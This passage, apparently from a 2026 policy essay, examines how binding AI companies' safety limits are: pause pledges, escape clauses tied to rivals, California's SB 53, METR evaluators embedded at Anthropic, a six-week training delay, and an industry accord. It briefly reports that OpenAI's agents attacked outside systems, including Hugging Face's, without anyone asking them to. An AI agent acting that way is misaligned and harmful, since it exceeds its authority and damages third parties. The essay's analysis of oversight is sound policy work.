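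Breaking the pledge appears to have done the company little harm beyond a loss of trust. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, seven months later, a leaked prospectus for the company's stock market debut laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Many other things affected that figure, but it suggests that the damage to the company's reputation was small compared with what it stood to gain by continuing to compete.

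### When a rival goes first

OpenAI wrote a similar escape clause into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the risks have changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

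OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect than Anthropic's 2024 clause. It applies only after a rival's release, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold. But outsiders would find it harder to check OpenAI's judgment that loosening its safeguards wouldn't add much risk.

Clauses like these can trigger one another. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards, and a second cites this to reduce its own by a fifth. A third can then cite both. Each may stay a little safer than the company it cites while the whole industry becomes less safe. The Washington Naval Treaty also freed every member when one left, but when Japan left, the American buildup that followed was a severe penalty for it. When AI companies loosen their safeguards, much of the harm falls on people outside the industry, so the prospect that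 rivals will follow deters them less.

### A law about following one's own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is complying, and protects employees who report violations. According to the legal publication Lawfare, both SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more.

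SB 53 lists subjects that the framework must cover but lets the company decide how strict to be. The company can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Like Cohen's sovereign, who must obey the ban on littering until he repeals it, the company is bound by its framework only until it changes it. A company that has promised to test every model for a month can't secretly stop after a week, but it can shorten the promised period to a week and publish its reasons.

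The requirement has some force, because a company that has to explain a change in public may decide against it, and one that wants to cut a corner in a hurry now has to put the change in writing. But the penalty doesn't grow with the company. A $1 million penalty is less than a day's revenue for a firm that takes in $500 million a year, the smallest the law covers. For a much larger firm, the legal penalty for a single violation is trivial, although the bad publicity may not be.

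SB 53 may also not cover the document that people care most about, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. If that is the framework SB 53 requires it to follow, the company can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing its obligations under the law.

Companies can't repeal SB 53, but Congress could override it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a broad override. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed, and that complying with federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

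### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His two main worries were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the software company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

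Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Syzov (2026) describes the terms in an article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether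 it thinks a removal was justified.

Amodei compared Anthropic's arrangement with METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

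Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and METR's freedom to publish answers part of the objection. The evaluators can tell the public things people could not otherwise learn, and they could say so if Anthropic removed them. They still can't stop a training run. Better detection makes a penalty more effective, but the main penalty here is embarrassment for Anthropic.

The arrangement is also very new. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

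### Six weeks and fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, for its next model. The delay would last six weeks or more, from November to January, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

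Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic held back a training run, though no known rule required it to. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can show restraint without a rigid pledge. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice to itself. Whether the six-week delay qualifies depends on how much Anthropic loses by it.

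Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a much lower estimate of its effect. In the model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Research continues while the training run waits, which preserves much of the progress. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Both assessments could be right, since a company might lose customers during a delay that does little to slow the technology.

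Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the training delay if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. The wait would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

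These forecasts are very uncertain, and they depend on how long the limit lasts. A single 14-day wait would do little, but waits repeated with each new model would add up. The temptation to skip them will probably grow as the models become more useful to researchers. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier, so it could avoid some waits by improving its models in smaller steps.

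Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. The AI Futures Project estimates that this wait would delay the same two milestones by about two months and by three and a half to five months, generously assuming that it applied to every improvement from January 2027. Companies also could not release themselves from a limit set by law. Until such a law passes, the main safeguard that Amodei (2026) offers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* is his company's own judgment. He writes that he thinks AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

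### Slowing down together

A company that holds back alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted developers to build a shared way to slow or stop development. A letter in July, described by Fortune (2026), asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The letter conceded that the world did not yet have the technical means or institutions to pace progress across the industry.

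On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor should then check the controls again, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process.

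The Accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. A moral obligation can restrain people only if someone is ready to hold them to it, and Trump, who had resisted new safety rules, was not an obvious person to do that. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

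A firmer agreement among the companies might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and Amodei acknowledged in his first essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" without government support.

Legal risk pushes companies toward weaker limits. A company can safely announce that it will delay its own model, but it may later change its mind. If rivals promise each other delays, each has a reason to keep its word, but a court may treat the exchange as a conspiracy. A company could avoid this problem by permanently giving up one of its own options, but none of the measures of autumn 2026 did so.

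### Who could lift these limits

Three of these limits differ more in who would notice a breach than in who could lift them.

| Limit | Who can lift it | Notice required | Cost of lifting it | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | None announced | Some loss of reputation, against an earlier start on the next model | Employees and probably METR's team, then the public if someone told it |
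| METR's access to Anthropic | Anthropic, according to Gyges | None announced | Loss of reputation, especially if METR protested | METR at once |
| A company's framework under SB 53 | The company can rewrite it, but can't repeal the duty to have one | None beforehand, with 30 days to publish a major change | Little for a rewrite, up to $1 million for each violation of the version in force | The public after a major rewrite, perhaps only employees after a secret breach |

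Together, these three checks make it harder for Anthropic to lift a limit in secret than any one of them would alone. Evaluators inside the company could notice if it quietly resumed training, and SB 53 could make it risky for the company to misdescribe its safety practices. Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, so investors might sue if it misled them about the delay. But if Anthropic openly announced that competition had forced it to start training early, it would face little beyond criticism.

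In mid-2026, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. Anthropic later chose to delay training, and that delay may last about as long as the suspension. But Anthropic can end the training delay on its own, whereas it needed the government's permission to bring back Fable 5.
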